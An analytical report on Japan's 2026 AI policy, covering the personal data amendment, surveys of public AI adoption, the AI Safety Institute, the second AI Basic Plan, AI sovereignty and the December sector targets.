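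### Personal data and the "AI colony"

The most disputed measure is the 2026 amendment of the personal information law (Act No. 56 of 2026), which is meant to give developers more data. Until the amendment, an organisation generally needed a person's consent to pass their data to another organisation. A hospital that wanted to share old scans with a company developing diagnostic software might have had to contact thousands of former patients.

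The amendment removes the need for consent when the recipient uses the data solely to compile statistics, or for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. Statistics describe a group and reveal nothing about any one member, and the law extends this reasoning to AI. For example, a model can learn what a tumour looks like from 100,000 scans without data on whose scans they were. Because the data must be used solely for these purposes, a company that also wanted to identify patients and offer them a treatment would presumably still need their consent.

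Organisations that use the exemption take on certain duties, and the amendment sets penalties for breaking them. The government's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act, has no penalties. The Cabinet Office does not give the size of the new penalties in its outline of the amendment. In July the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, still had to write the detailed rules. A hospital needs these rules to know exactly which projects qualify before it hands over its records.

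Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*, describes the debate in early June, when the Diet had not yet passed the bill to let AI developers use medical and criminal records without individual consent. Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, defended the bill by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it failed to keep up. Stanciuc explains that the phrase refers to a country that cannot build its own AI and has to depend on systems and rules that others set.

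Matsumoto's case is strongest for medical AI. Japanese hospitals hold many records that foreign developers do not have. Asking everyone for consent is slow and can distort the data, because some former patients have died or moved, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A model trained only on data from patients who agreed could work less well for everyone else.

Matsumoto's argument is weaker on independence, because it assumes that the benefit will go to Japanese companies. The Cabinet Office's outline does not mention limiting the exemption to them. If foreign developers can use it on the same terms, the data may strengthen the companies that Matsumoto wanted Japan to depend on less.

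The privacy objection is also serious. People tell doctors things they would tell nobody else, and consent lets them decide who else may know. The comparison with statistics is imperfect too, because AI models, unlike a table of averages, sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Developers can reduce this risk by removing names and testing the finished model, but someone with a rare disease may still be recognisable from a few details. The benefit of using criminal records is less obvious than that of using medical records, and a person could lose a job or a home if their record leaked.

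The amendment may also work against the government's effort to win trust. Privacy is one of the worries AI users mention most often, and the law takes away a choice they used to have. Strict rules and visible enforcement could limit the damage. If patient records leaked soon after the change, information campaigns probably could not fully repair the harm to public trust.

### Does worry keep people away?

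The first plan kept the draft's argument that more people will use AI if it is safe. The Cabinet Office considers it essential to "dispel public anxiety" if people are to try AI. This approach will work only if anxiety is a major reason people don't use it.

In October 2025 NACS, an association of Japanese consumer advisers, collected 345 valid questionnaires from visitors to a consumer event in Tokyo. More than half had used generative AI, but some held back because they were worried or knew too little about it. Visitors to a consumer event may think about risks more than most people do, so the survey can't show how common such reluctance is among the general population.

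The communications ministry's larger survey points to other reasons. Among people who had never used a text service, 42.4 percent saw no need for it and 38.8 percent did not know how to use it. Only 10.4 percent cited leaks, security or safety, and 6.5 percent doubted the quality. Respondents could give more than one reason.

Since 45 percent of all respondents had never used such a service, those held back by concerns about security or safety make up less than 5 percent of the whole sample. Even if the government reassured them and they all started, use would rise by less than five percentage points. Teaching everyone who does not know how to use these services could raise it by more than 17 points.

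The same survey shows that worry and use can grow together. The share of people in Japan who had ever used generative AI more than doubled in a year, while the share who saw a risk rose for every danger the ministry asked about in both years. About three quarters thought people might mistake realistic fakes for real images or recordings. Part of the increase in worry came from people forming an opinion, because "don't know" answers fell from about 21 to 12 percent. The ministry had also added teenagers to the sample. Still, worry and use would be unlikely to rise so quickly together if worry were the main barrier.

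International figures do not fit the theory well either. 小岩井 (2026), a science journalist, cites a comparison of nine countries in which 59.3 percent of Japanese did not trust AI, by far the highest share, followed by China with 35.4 percent. Yet China has the highest use of the four countries in the communications ministry's surveys. Distrust may slow adoption in Japan, but the Chinese example suggests that people can use a tool despite doubting it.

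The secretariat of the Consumer Commission, an independent body within the Cabinet Office, ran an online survey of 1,442 generative AI users from 16 to 18 February 2026. It screened 30,001 people to find 103 men and 103 women in each of seven age groups, from the teens to the seventies and over. About six in ten users worried about the spread of false information, and about as many worried about privacy and a decline in their own ability to think, according to 客观日本's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026).

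Despite these worries, 70 percent used AI at least once a week. Most used it for less than an hour at a time. 57 percent said it had improved their lives, and 1.5 percent said it had made them worse. The commission's secretariat reports that more than half trusted generative AI and more than half were using it more often than before. At least some people must therefore both trust AI and worry about it, perhaps because they trust it with a recipe or a letter but not with their health records.

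The survey covered only users, so it left out people who had never started because they were worried. It does show that worry does not stop most users from coming back. Together with the reasons that non-users give, this finding makes the plan's claim look much too strong for first use.

Worry may have more influence on what people use AI for than on whether they try it. In the communications ministry's survey, 16 percent of respondents would consider using AI to understand information only under certain conditions, compared with 27 percent for advice on health, life or the future that people normally seek from a professional. The ministry suggests that AI use could grow if more people knew of specific examples in which the risks are well managed. Better safety could thus lead people to use AI for more serious matters, but the share of people who have ever tried it would not reflect that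 change.

Some people who say they do not need AI may instead be uneasy about it, and a survey cannot easily separate the two reasons. But the most common reason officials gave for avoiding GENAI was also that they did not know how to use it, even though their employer had approved the system and protected the data. Fear is therefore less likely to be the hidden reason behind most of the other answers.

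In June the commission's secretariat gave a better reason for making AI safer. It believed that users find AI convenient but don't fully trust it, and that few expect to stop using it. It considered their caution healthy but said there could still be a problem. People who rely on a chatbot for decisions or company may not notice how it affects them, so they are unlikely to complain. They already use AI, and they need protection whether or not protecting them raises the usage rate.

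### The guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

On 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet adopted the plan, the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires. The guidelines set out the government's view of how to research, develop and use AI appropriately, and encourage businesses and citizens to take their own steps. A company that ignores them faces no penalty under the Act.

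Ministries have since prepared more specific guidelines in line with them, and in October 2026 the Digital Agency adopted rules for the safe use of GENAI. Further guidance is to cover AI agents in public administration and the unauthorised use of people's voices. Voluntary guidelines can still influence companies if large customers write them into contracts. The government could do this when it buys AI, and its plans already commit it to procuring AI appropriately.

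AISI tests how AI models behave, for example how well they can find weaknesses in computer systems. Under the second plan, it is also to write safety guidance for AI agents, collect reports of flaws and incidents from around the world, help draft international standards and share information in a crisis. The government wants ministries to use AISI's test results when they make rules.

In its first plan, the government promised to double AISI's staff of about 30 immediately, which would still leave it with far fewer people than the British institute's 200 or so. Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 included 24 billion yen for all measures to make AI trustworthy. AISI is only one of these measures, so its own budget is probably well below the British institute's initial 20 billion yen.

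Nearly seven months later, the second plan reported that the government had strengthened AISI's functions. It listed recruiting technical experts as a future task, but gave no staff number and did not repeat the promise to double the staff. AISI may have grown in the meantime, but the government gave it more work without showing that the government had kept this promise, its most precise one on safety.

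Recruitment is hard because AISI competes for specialists with AI companies, which can pay more. Ministries can lend officials to add staff quickly, but few of these officials can test an advanced model, so the number of technical staff would be a better measure of progress than total headcount.

More evaluators would also do little to raise the public usage rate, because very few people check a government test report before using a chatbot. AISI matters more to ministries, hospitals and banks, which have to justify their choice of system and could avoid AI altogether if no independent body had evaluated the systems.

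### Voluntary or binding rules

The Cabinet Office defends the voluntary approach mainly because AI changes so quickly. Under what it calls "responsible agile governance", officials issue guidance, observe the results and revise it in short cycles, while companies build controls into their products and train their staff. The experts who called for the AI Promotion Act in 2024 also feared that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. Within half a year of the first plan, AI agents had changed the risks so much that the Cabinet Office rewrote large parts of the plan. A detailed law from 2024 could already have been out of date, so the argument about speed has some weight.

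The newspaper publishers' association takes the opposite view and wants legislation for generative AI. Guidelines give its members nothing they can enforce against companies that use their articles without permission.

The Consumer Commission's secretariat does not call for binding rules in general, but it points to another weakness of voluntary ones. They work best when customers can see bad behaviour and go elsewhere. When a company promises not to train on what consumers type, they have to take its word because they cannot see whether it does. A company that breaks the promise may therefore lose no customers to honest competitors.

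Besides issuing guidance, the government has attached penalties to the new exemption for personal data and is considering changes to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act to protect people's voices from imitation. The second plan also commits it to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act. Guidance suits new uses whose dangers nobody understands well yet. Binding rules are easier to justify where people cannot check what a company does or undo the harm, as with leaked medical records. Such rules would probably bring in few new users, given people's reasons for not using AI, so the reason to adopt them is to prevent harm.

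## AI use in 2026: whether half the public has been reached

In three 2026 surveys, more than half of respondents had used generative AI. Whether half the public has used it depends on which ages are included and whether trying it once counts as use.

### The surveys

In January and February 2026, the communications ministry surveyed 1,236 people aged 15 to 69 through an online panel. It reported in its 2026 white paper, published on 24 July, that 58.8 percent were using generative AI or had used it in the past, compared with 26.7 percent the year before. The answer options were the same in both years, but the ministry added people aged 15 to 19 to the 2026 sample, and 91.7 percent of them had used AI. Without them, the rate is 52.2 percent, according to a footnote.

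News services, including MLex in *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026), compare the new figure directly with the old one, which gives a rise of 32 points. In the age range that both surveys cover, the rise is 25.5 points, so about a fifth of the apparent increase comes from adding teenagers to the survey.

In February, the Consumer Commission screened 30,001 people aged ten and over online, including people over 70. 客观日本 reported that 55 percent had used generative AI, 29 percent knew of it but had never used it, and 16 percent did not know of it. Awareness had probably grown fast. In results the Nomura Research Institute published in January 2025, 40 percent of people aged 15 to 79 did not know of generative AI and only 9 percent had used it, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大*.

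The newest figures come from the Nippon Research Center, which has surveyed people aged 20 to 69 about generative AI four times a year since 2023. In June 2026, 56.3 percent had used it, the survey's first result above half, and 50.4 percent were "currently using" it, according to Nippon.com's *Generative AI Use on the Rise* (2026). Only about one in ten of those who had tried it had therefore stopped.

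| Age | Ministry, early 2025 | Ministry, early 2026 | Nippon Research Center, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | – | 91.7% | – |
| 20–29 | 44.7% | 78.2% | 68% |
| 30–39 | 23.8% | 56.3% | 61% |
| 40–49 | 29.6% | 49.0% | 58% |
| 50–59 | 19.9% | 44.2% | 55% |
| 60–69 | 15.5% | 33.5% | 45% |

The two series show similar overall use but different age gaps. The ministry found a gap of 45 percentage points between people in their twenties and those in their sixties, while the Nippon Research Center found a gap of 23. Use among people in their twenties is unlikely to have fallen by ten points in four months, so the two samples probably differ in some way.

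A survey of full-time employees by the research company PRIZMA also suggests that the age gap is shrinking. 久遠 (2026) reports in *生成AI利用の世代差、1年で24ptから10ptに縮小 40代・50代が急伸* that use rose from 48 to 56 percent among employees in their fifties, and that the gap between them and employees in their twenties shrank from 24 points to 10. By these figures, use among employees in their twenties fell from about 72 to 66 percent, so part of the narrowing may be chance.

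### Has Japan reached 50 percent?

More than half of people in Japan aged 20 to 69 had probably tried generative AI by February 2026. Press reports compared this measure with the draft's targets. The survey result was 52.2 percent, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true figure could still be just below half. If use rose evenly over the year, the share was already about 48 percent when reporters saw the draft in early December, which would have almost met the first target. Nobody could have known this then because the latest published survey was ten months old.

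The surveyed ages, 15 to 69, cover about two thirds of the population, or 81 million people. If 58.8 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else used AI, the rate for the whole population would be 45 percent, which is less than half.

The figure of 58.8 percent is also too high for that age range, because the equal age quotas give teenagers too much weight. Weighted by each age group's actual population, the ministry's rates give about 43 million users, or 54 percent of people aged 15 to 69.

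The assumed 20 percent for everyone else can also be improved. The Children and Families Agency found that 30.8 percent of junior high school pupils and, as Jiji Press reported, 8.6 percent of elementary school pupils used AI, which adds only about 1 million users. The 29 million people aged 70 or over affect the national rate far more. In early 2026 that rate was 36 percent if none of them used AI, and 44 percent if they used it as much as people in their sixties. For half the country to have used AI, about 59 percent of them would have had to be users, a higher rate than among people in their thirties.

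| Who counts as a user (ministry survey, early 2026) | Share |
|---|---|
| Aged 15–69, has ever used AI, as published | 58.8% |
| Aged 15–69, has ever used AI, real age structure | about 54% |
| Aged 20–69, has ever used AI, as published | 52.2% |
| Whole population, has ever used AI | 36–44% |
| Aged 15–69, uses AI at least once a week | about 38% |

The Consumer Commission's result of 55 percent looks more favourable, but it comes from an online survey, which cannot reach the 12 to 13 million people over 69 who do not use the internet. Applied to everyone aged ten or over, it would mean that 63 million people, or 51 percent of the population, had used AI. If none of those older people offline had used AI, the national rate would be about 46 percent. It would be lower still if the people screened were younger on average than the population.

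By June the country was closer to half. The Nippon Research Center's rate implies about 42 million users aged 20 to 69. If teenagers used AI at the ministry's high rate, and people over 69 used it at the same rate as those in their sixties, the total would be almost exactly half the population. Both assumptions are generous, so the true share in June was more likely in the low or mid-40s in percentage terms. If use kept growing at the previous year's pace, the share could have passed half by the end of 2026.

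The ministry's rate for teenagers may also be far too high, since the Children and Families Agency had found only about half that rate among high school students. But a September survey by the internet company CyberAgent found a rate above 80 percent among high school students, according to 今井 (2026), in *生成AI利用率、高校生・大学生が8割超！ 社会人は5割台にとどまる【サイバーエージェント調べ】*. If the true rate at ages 15 to 19 was 50 percent in early 2026, use among people aged 15 to 69 was 51 percent instead of 54. If the ministry also overestimated adult use by a few points, the overall rate was below half.

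About 38 percent of everyone in the ministry's survey used AI at least once a week, well short of half. Among users, 29.9 percent used it almost every day and another 35.5 percent at least once a week. The share of all respondents was nearly the same in the Consumer Commission's survey, where about 72 percent of users were weekly users.

Japan is still far from its 80 percent target, even among people aged 20 to 69. If everyone aged 20 to 39 used AI, about 70 percent of people aged 40 to 69 would also have to use it to reach the target. In early 2026, about 43 percent of that older group had ever tried it.

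### The gap with other countries

The ministry's new figures are 75.6 percent for both the United States and Germany and 93.6 percent for China. These figures also include teenagers for the first time, so averaging each country's five adult age groups gives a fairer comparison with the year before.

| Aged 20–69 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Japan's gap, early 2025 | Japan's gap, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
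| Japan | 26.7% | 52.2% | – | – |
| Germany | 59.2% | 71.1% | 32.5 points | 18.9 points |
| United States | 68.8% | 74.4% | 42.1 points | 22.2 points |
| China | 81.2% | 93.1% | 54.5 points | 40.9 points |

Japan's gap with all three countries has narrowed, and its gap with the United States has shrunk by almost half. According to the government's second AI plan, which the Cabinet adopted ten days before the white paper came out, Japan's gap with growing countries widened until 2025. The gap in personal use did widen between the surveys of early 2024 and early 2025, but it then narrowed. The Cabinet Office's July slides still gave Japan's usage rate as 9.1 percent in a headline, a figure two surveys out of date, and as 26.7 percent further down the page.

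Part of the narrowing was bound to happen, because AI use has little room left to grow in a country where 81 percent of people have tried it. Measured in time, Japan has not clearly caught up. If use rose evenly between surveys, Germany reached Japan's early 2026 level of 52.2 percent in about the autumn of 2024, and the United States reached it in about the spring of that year. China had passed it by early 2024. Japan was therefore still between one and two years behind Germany and the United States, and more than two years behind China.

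Countries differ more in how many people use AI regularly than in how many have tried it. In Japan, 38 percent of all respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with about 58 percent in the United States and Germany and 81 percent in China. Japanese users also mostly use text services. In Japan, 55.0 percent had used one, not far below the 65.4 percent in the United States, but only 7.0 percent had used AI to write code, compared with 35.4 percent in the United States, 33.5 percent in China and 25.0 percent in Germany.

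Microsoft's estimates put the countries in a very different order. The Cabinet Office's slides cite the company's figures for the share of each country's population that used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Japan ranks 48th with 22.5 percent, the United States 21st with 31.3 percent and China 59th with 16.4 percent. The figure for China is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 93.6 percent. Microsoft probably sees little of what people do on Chinese services, while the ministry's online panel probably overstates use in China. Both sources show that Japan is behind the United States and that its AI use is growing fast. Microsoft ranks Japan's growth since the first half of 2025 third in the world.

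### Use at work

A much lower figure circulated in August 2026, putting AI use among Japanese workers at only 8.4 percent. The BBC used it in a report on slow adoption by Japanese companies, and Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, repeated it in *บริษัทญี่ปุ่นยังไม่กล้าให้ AI ทำงานแทนคน*. The Thai article compared it with 50 percent for the United States and 32 percent for Britain, but those two figures come from other statistics.

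The 8.4 percent figure comes from *AI use in the Japanese workplace*, a chapter in an OECD study. The OECD took it from a web survey of 22,000 employees that the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training conducted mostly in June 2024, so the figure was two years old when it made the news.

The institute chose its sample with unusual care. Toda (2026), a former OECD economist, explains in *日本における人工知能と労働政策について* that it matched the sample to the 2020 census in 2,200 combinations of occupation, type of contract, sex, age and region. The definition of a user covers any kind of AI, and even includes employees whom an AI system manages, but it counts only people who say that their company uses AI. Someone who quietly drafted emails with ChatGPT at a company without AI would therefore seem to be left out. For generative AI alone, the share of users was 6.4 percent.

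The OECD could compare Japan with seven other countries in only two industries. In finance and insurance, 17.8 percent of Japanese employees used AI, compared with an average of 42.4 percent in the other countries. In manufacturing, the figures were 8.9 and 29.3 percent. The foreign figures date from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the real gap was probably wider by 2024. Within Japan, use was 13.8 percent in Tokyo and 2.5 percent in rural Shimane.

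Use at work has since grown a great deal. The economist Masayuki Morikawa (2025) found in *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場* that 11.7 percent of workers used AI in their jobs in November 2024. In a second paper, *人工知能・ロボット利用と生産性効果のダイナミクス*, Morikawa (2025) reports that the share in the machinery industry more than doubled within a year to 34 percent. Media Innovation's machine-written digest of six surveys, *生成AI導入企業44.0%へ倍増も個人利用が先行、文書作成に用途集中 公開調査6件の統合分析* (2026), gives a figure of 38.2 percent for company employees in general. The samples differ, but 8.4 percent is clearly now too low a figure for Japanese workplaces.

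AI still saves little working time. The users in Morikawa's study applied it to about 12 percent of their work and did that part about 20 percent more efficiently, which saved them roughly 2.4 percent of their working time, or less than 1 percent when averaged over everyone in the industry. People who had used AI for longer reported larger gains.

### What companies report

Estimates of how many companies use AI range from under half to almost nine in ten:

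- The white paper gives 86.4 percent of companies using generative AI for at least one task, up from 55.2 percent.
- The finance ministry's figure, which Bangkokbiznews cites from the BBC, is 75 percent for AI of any kind, up from 11 percent five years earlier.
- Media Innovation cites a survey by the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, in which 44.0 percent of companies had introduced generative AI, up from 22.6 percent.
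- In a Reuters poll, 16 percent of companies had deployed AI across their operations and about 60 percent used it only in some parts, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan’s AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026).

The white paper's figure is the highest. It again excludes managers who did not know their company's AI policy, and it would fall to 80 percent if all of them were counted as working for companies without AI. In the published figures, Japan's gap with the United States shrank from 35 percentage points to less than five.

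Much of this use is shallow, according to other answers in the same survey. In Japan, 27.0 percent of managers reported no organised effort to improve work with generative AI, compared with at most 4.9 percent in the other three countries. Even for meeting minutes and emails, the most common use, only 11.3 percent said their company had rebuilt the process around AI, while 35.2 percent said employees simply used it to speed up their own work. But small companies are catching up, and 58.1 percent now have a policy of using generative AI, up from about 34 percent a year earlier.

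Two observers interviewed by the BBC blame caution. Austin Xu, a co-founder of the American start-up Kuse AI, said that decisions need approval at many levels and that companies accept almost no mistakes by AI in dealings with customers. Xu has a commercial interest because he sells AI to such companies, but the management professor Parissa Haghirian made a similar point. She thinks Japanese companies limit AI to low-risk work, such as documents and summaries, because they fear errors and damage to their reputation.

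This may help explain why few managers in Japan are impressed with AI. PwC Japan, a consulting group, surveyed about 3,000 managers in six countries in February and March 2026. Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations of AI* reports that only 9 percent of those in Japan said AI had performed well above expectations, compared with 38 percent in the United States, 32 percent in Britain, 18 percent in China, 17 percent in Germany and 11 percent in South Korea. Another 47 percent in Japan said it had met their expectations.

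The 9 percent is a share of managers at companies with sales of at least 50 billion yen, so it does not cover small businesses. With around 500 people surveyed per country, the difference from South Korea could be due to chance. The difference from the United States is far too large to be chance, but it does not necessarily mean that AI works worse in Japan, because Japanese managers may have expected more or been more reluctant to choose an enthusiastic answer. Better evidence of weak results is that 40 percent of those promoting AI in Japan said it had produced benefits for customers and employees, compared with more than 70 percent in the United States and Britain.

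### What caused the rise

The AI plan cannot explain the jump in the ministry's survey. The Cabinet adopted it on 23 December 2025 and the ministry surveyed its panel in the following two months, so nearly all the growth came before the plan. The AI Promotion Act was a few months older, but it contains no programme for private users. The 100,000 officials who had access to GENAI by May 2026 are about 0.1 percent of people aged 20 to 69, and most of them gained access after the survey.

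Japan's growth was also normal for a country at its stage of adoption. It gained 25.5 points in the year to early 2026, and Germany, the United States and China had each gained between 22 and 25 points the year before. The main causes are therefore probably shared by all four countries, such as better products, free access and people copying their friends and colleagues.

**Better models** may explain why AI use in Japan grew when it did. Citing Microsoft's study, the Cabinet Office attributes the rapid growth to a large improvement in how well language models handle Japanese, which made them useful for more everyday and professional tasks. This is plausible, since a chatbot that writes awkward Japanese is little help in writing to a customer. But Microsoft sells AI, and use also rose by 12 points in Germany and China, where better Japanese doesn't explain the increase.

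The most common reason Japanese users in the ministry's survey gave for using AI was that it was free or cheap (53.9 percent), ahead of saving time (42.8 percent). Free chatbots already existed in 2024, so price alone cannot have caused the jump.

AI **built into search engines and phones** reaches people who would never look for a chatbot. In the Nippon Research Center's survey, 29.0 percent used Google's Gemini, almost as many as the 30.3 percent who used ChatGPT, and 62.9 percent listed gathering information as a purpose. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine or an Android phone. In the PRIZMA survey, only 8.2 percent of employees in their fifties used the AI mode in search, up from 3.9 percent. Surveys could miss much of this effect, because people who only read an AI summary above their search results may not think of themselves as users.

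Employers probably contributed a good deal to the rise in AI use among people of working age. The share of workers who use AI in their jobs seems to have risen by about as much as the share of adults who have ever tried it. This does not show that use at work came first, because many employees may have tried AI at home and then taken it to work. Employers cannot explain why use more than doubled among people in their sixties, many of whom have retired, or why it is highest among teenagers.

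When each age group is weighted by its population, people aged 40 to 69 account for about 10 million of the roughly 19 million new AI users aged 20 to 69. People in their twenties gained the most in percentage points, but Japan has many more older adults. The science journalist 小岩井 attributes much of the increase to people under 30, but an explanation that fits only students and young employees leaves out more than half of the growth.

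The ministry asked people why they use AI, but not where they first tried it or who suggested it. Interviewing the same people every few months would help to separate the causes. A fair test of the government's own measures would be whether use grows faster after mid-2026 among the people they reach, such as employees of small companies that receive subsidies, than among similar people they do not reach.

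## The second plan of July 2026 and the targets set since

The Cabinet replaced its first AI Basic Plan after less than seven months. Takaichi had asked in December 2025 for a fuller plan by the summer. AI had also changed since then, and the government shifted its emphasis from people trying the technology to organisations rebuilding their work around it.

### AI agents and cyberattacks

In the second plan, the government describes the rapid spread of AI agents as the main change since December. These agents plan their own steps, check the results and correct their mistakes, so one agent might process a whole application, from reading the form to sending the reply. The government now considers the ability to use agents part of national strength, including defence.

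The same abilities help attackers. An agent can look for a weakness in a computer system, build an attack, run it and adjust it if it fails. In its comments on the draft, the Japan Association of New Economy described AI that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws as a realistic threat, and gave Anthropic's model Mythos as an example.

The government also wants to use the most capable models for cyber defence. Officials are to check critical government systems with them, and to try out protective measures in fields such as finance before extending them elsewhere. Defenders who find a flaw before an attacker does can fix it, but the repair can take much longer than finding the flaw, especially in old systems.

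Agents also make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. A footnote in the plan describes three arrangements under discussion. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part directly in the task. With a "human on the loop", a person designs and monitors the process while AI does the work. With a "human in the lead", people use AI as a tool and keep the initiative in decisions. The government does not choose among them. The association asked how often a person would have to step in under each arrangement, and how an agent could work with a human in the loop at all. This is a practical problem because an agent that waits for approval at every step saves little time.

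### The draft and the comments on it

The English translation of the Cabinet Office's draft is dated 19 June 2026, and the translation of the finished plan is dated 14 July. The Cabinet very probably approved the plan on 14 July, since that was a Tuesday, one of the two weekdays on which it normally meets.

The Japan Association of New Economy submitted 25 comments on 23 June, the first of which complained that the comment period was under a week. The association asked for about a month, but the adopted text keeps the draft's passage on consulting experts unchanged, and that passage sets no minimum period.

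One change does match a complaint by the association, which objected that "autonomously acting AI", the Japanese draft's term for agentic AI, had no agreed definition. The text that the Cabinet Office put to the AI Strategic Headquarters in July uses "agent-type AI" instead. The association had suggested a different solution, so its letter may not have prompted the change.

Two of the association's more substantial requests had no visible effect. One concerned public contracts. Ministries often demand long specifications and a record of earlier projects, and they plan for a one-off purchase within a single year. The association argued that such rules keep out start-ups and companies that rent out software online. It wanted ministries to start with small trials and expand them if they work. The government hopes to create early demand for Japanese AI, so the lack of visible change is a serious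 weakness.

The association's other request was for less liability for companies that follow official guidelines. It argued that companies otherwise have no incentive to follow voluntary rules. This is overstated, since customers can also insist on the rules, but a legal benefit would certainly help. The danger is that someone harmed by AI would get less compensation because a company had followed outdated guidelines. The government has promised only to keep studying who should be liable.

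### From trying AI to AI transformation

The first plan's slogan was to try AI. The second plan keeps that advice but makes "AI transformation", or AX, its main goal. Every organisation is to rethink how it makes decisions and works on the assumption that AI is available. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in April, had already proposed bringing AX to industry, government and daily life and making an "AI-driven nation" a national goal.

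BSA (2026), an association of global software companies, welcomed the emphasis on AX. Its members sell the kind of software that such a transformation requires.

The plan contains few examples of AX, but officials gave the expert panel some on 26 October. Residents now often have to find out about a benefit and apply for it, and staff then check and copy their documents. By 2030, linked data and AI could identify people who need support, and offices could offer it before anyone applies. In a disaster, authorities could detect damage early and respond automatically instead of waiting for reports. These examples come from 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

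A chatbot that helps an official check the same application form faster would not count as AX. The distinction is useful because many Japanese companies use AI only to speed up existing tasks. AX is also riskier, because if an automatic system misses someone who is entitled to a benefit, that person may never find out. Offices would therefore still need to accept applications.

To encourage such changes, the government added a fourth principle to the three in the first plan: organisations should experiment and learn from mistakes, without clinging to precedent or expecting to be infallible. This is hard to follow in a ministry, where a failed experiment can damage an official's career.

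### Vertical and physical AI

The second plan concentrates on physical AI and vertical AI, whereas the first covered AI of all kinds. A Cabinet Office strategy paper defines vertical AI as a system that combines data, models and applications for a particular field. The fields include the oceans, space and scientific research, and the paper cites an expected market of about 3 trillion yen in 2030.

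Officials expect vertical AI to help develop physical AI. In a shipyard, for example, software could record how experienced welders deal with different joints, and a robot could later use those records. The government also wants workplaces to begin with the data they have, without first organizing all of it perfectly. This makes it easier to start, although a robot probably needs more reliable data than a search tool does.

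In a Cabinet Office paper from April, one expert supported this focus on the grounds that even an excellent general model does not solve an industry's problems without a lot of additional work in each field. The expert also warned that some fields offer quick results, while others are very hard but could bring large gains. "Vertical AI" is therefore too broad to be a priority, and funding priorities have to be set in the strategies for each field.

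### What the government means by AI sovereignty

The new plan also introduces "AI sovereignty", which means that Japan can choose and run trustworthy AI when it needs to, without depending too heavily on any one country or company. In everyday use, "sovereign AI" often refers to a model that a country builds for itself. A chapter heading in the English edition of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty".

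This sovereignty has two parts. "Strategic autonomy" is the ability to keep operating if a supplier withdraws, for example by using several models and switching between them. "Strategic indispensability" means supplying things other countries need, such as chip-making materials, so they have a reason not to cut Japan off. The government calls this sovereignty "open" because it intends to share the work with friendly countries.

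The definition broadened between June and July. The draft listed computing power, data platforms and applications as areas where Japan should become more independent in government, defence and critical infrastructure. The adopted plan adds models to the list, and a promise to secure the autonomy of everything "from minerals to software". Most ministries and companies can realistically aim to choose between suppliers, but independence on that scale is unrealistic for a country that imports most of its raw materials, unless the government counts secure supplies from friendly countries as independence.

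Using several models also gives less protection if they all come from one country, because a single export ban could cut them all off. A ministry would need at least one model that it could run in Japan without foreign permission. The Japan Association of New Economy went further and wanted the definition to cover where AI runs, who controls it and what technical environment it runs in. It also recommended technology that protects data even while a computer is processing it. The government did not include these conditions, although they would make the promise of sovereignty much easier to check.

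### "Almost all citizens", but no number

The second plan again sets no numerical target for AI use. The government aims for a society in which "almost all citizens", across generations and regions, "routinely deploy AI". The Japanese text has the same aim, and its word for "routinely" means "daily" or "in everyday life".

The new aim is more ambitious than the one in the first plan, when the government wanted nearly all citizens to be willing to try AI. Under the new wording, trying AI once would not count. Only about 38 percent of people aged 15 to 69 used AI weekly in early 2026, so Japan is much further from this aim than it would seem from the share who have ever tried AI.

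The government has not defined "almost all" or "routinely", and it has set no date. The chapter on follow-up repeats the promise of "appropriate benchmarks". The plan's few figures include the number of government employees with access to AI, 180,000, and investment projections to fiscal 2040.

Officials have begun to choose the benchmarks. 日本時事新聞 reports that a working group of six, including Matsuo, was due to start in November and to settle the indicators and how to monitor them by the end of fiscal 2026, in March 2027. The group is to discuss how to measure changes in how organisations work, not just the share that have introduced AI, and whether public and private investment should be an indicator. On that schedule, the government would have its first official benchmarks more than a year after it first promised them and about three months before the third plan, which it expects around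 June 2027.

### Third behind the United States and China

On 25 November 2026, Jiji Press reported a different kind of goal in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), which is for Japan to become a leading AI nation behind only the United States and China. The government intends to include the aim in its three main national security documents when it revises them at the end of the year. The same day, the Liberal Democratic Party broadly approved an outline of the documents' sections on economic security, which also call for less reliance on foreign AI and heavy investment in self-driving vehicles and physical AI.

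The report doesn't say how the ranking would be measured, and Japan's place depends heavily on which measure the government picks. China ranks below Japan in Microsoft's estimates of AI use, so the aim of being "third behind the United States and China" would not fit that measure. Japan would do far better in a ranking of industrial robots. Its rank also depends on what other countries do, so Japan could double its investment and still fall behind a rival that tripled its own.

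As a statement of priorities, the goal may help ministries argue for money, but no one can use it to judge whether a policy has worked until the government says what it is counting.

### The action plan of 7 December

The government set more precise targets for industries short of workers. On 1 October Takaichi had asked three ministers, including Toshiharu Furukawa, by then minister for AI strategy, for an action plan by the end of the year. The task went to a new council on AI and digital reform, which the government had decided in July to create by reorganising an older one, according to the デジタル行財政改革会議's *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* (2026).

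The council approved the action plan on Monday, 7 December. Astro Awani's *Jepun tetapkan sasaran penggunaan AI bagi sektor hadapi kekurangan tenaga kerja*, a Malaysian report that draws on Kyodo News, lists the following targets:

| Field | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | At least 50% of firms use AI | 2030 |
| Construction | AI saves work equal to that of 25,000 technical and 23,000 administrative staff | 2030 |
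| Hospitals | At least 50% use AI | 2031 |
| Health care | 30% lower turnover among nurses and other professionals | 2031 |
| Nursing care | 30% less overtime on average | 2031 |
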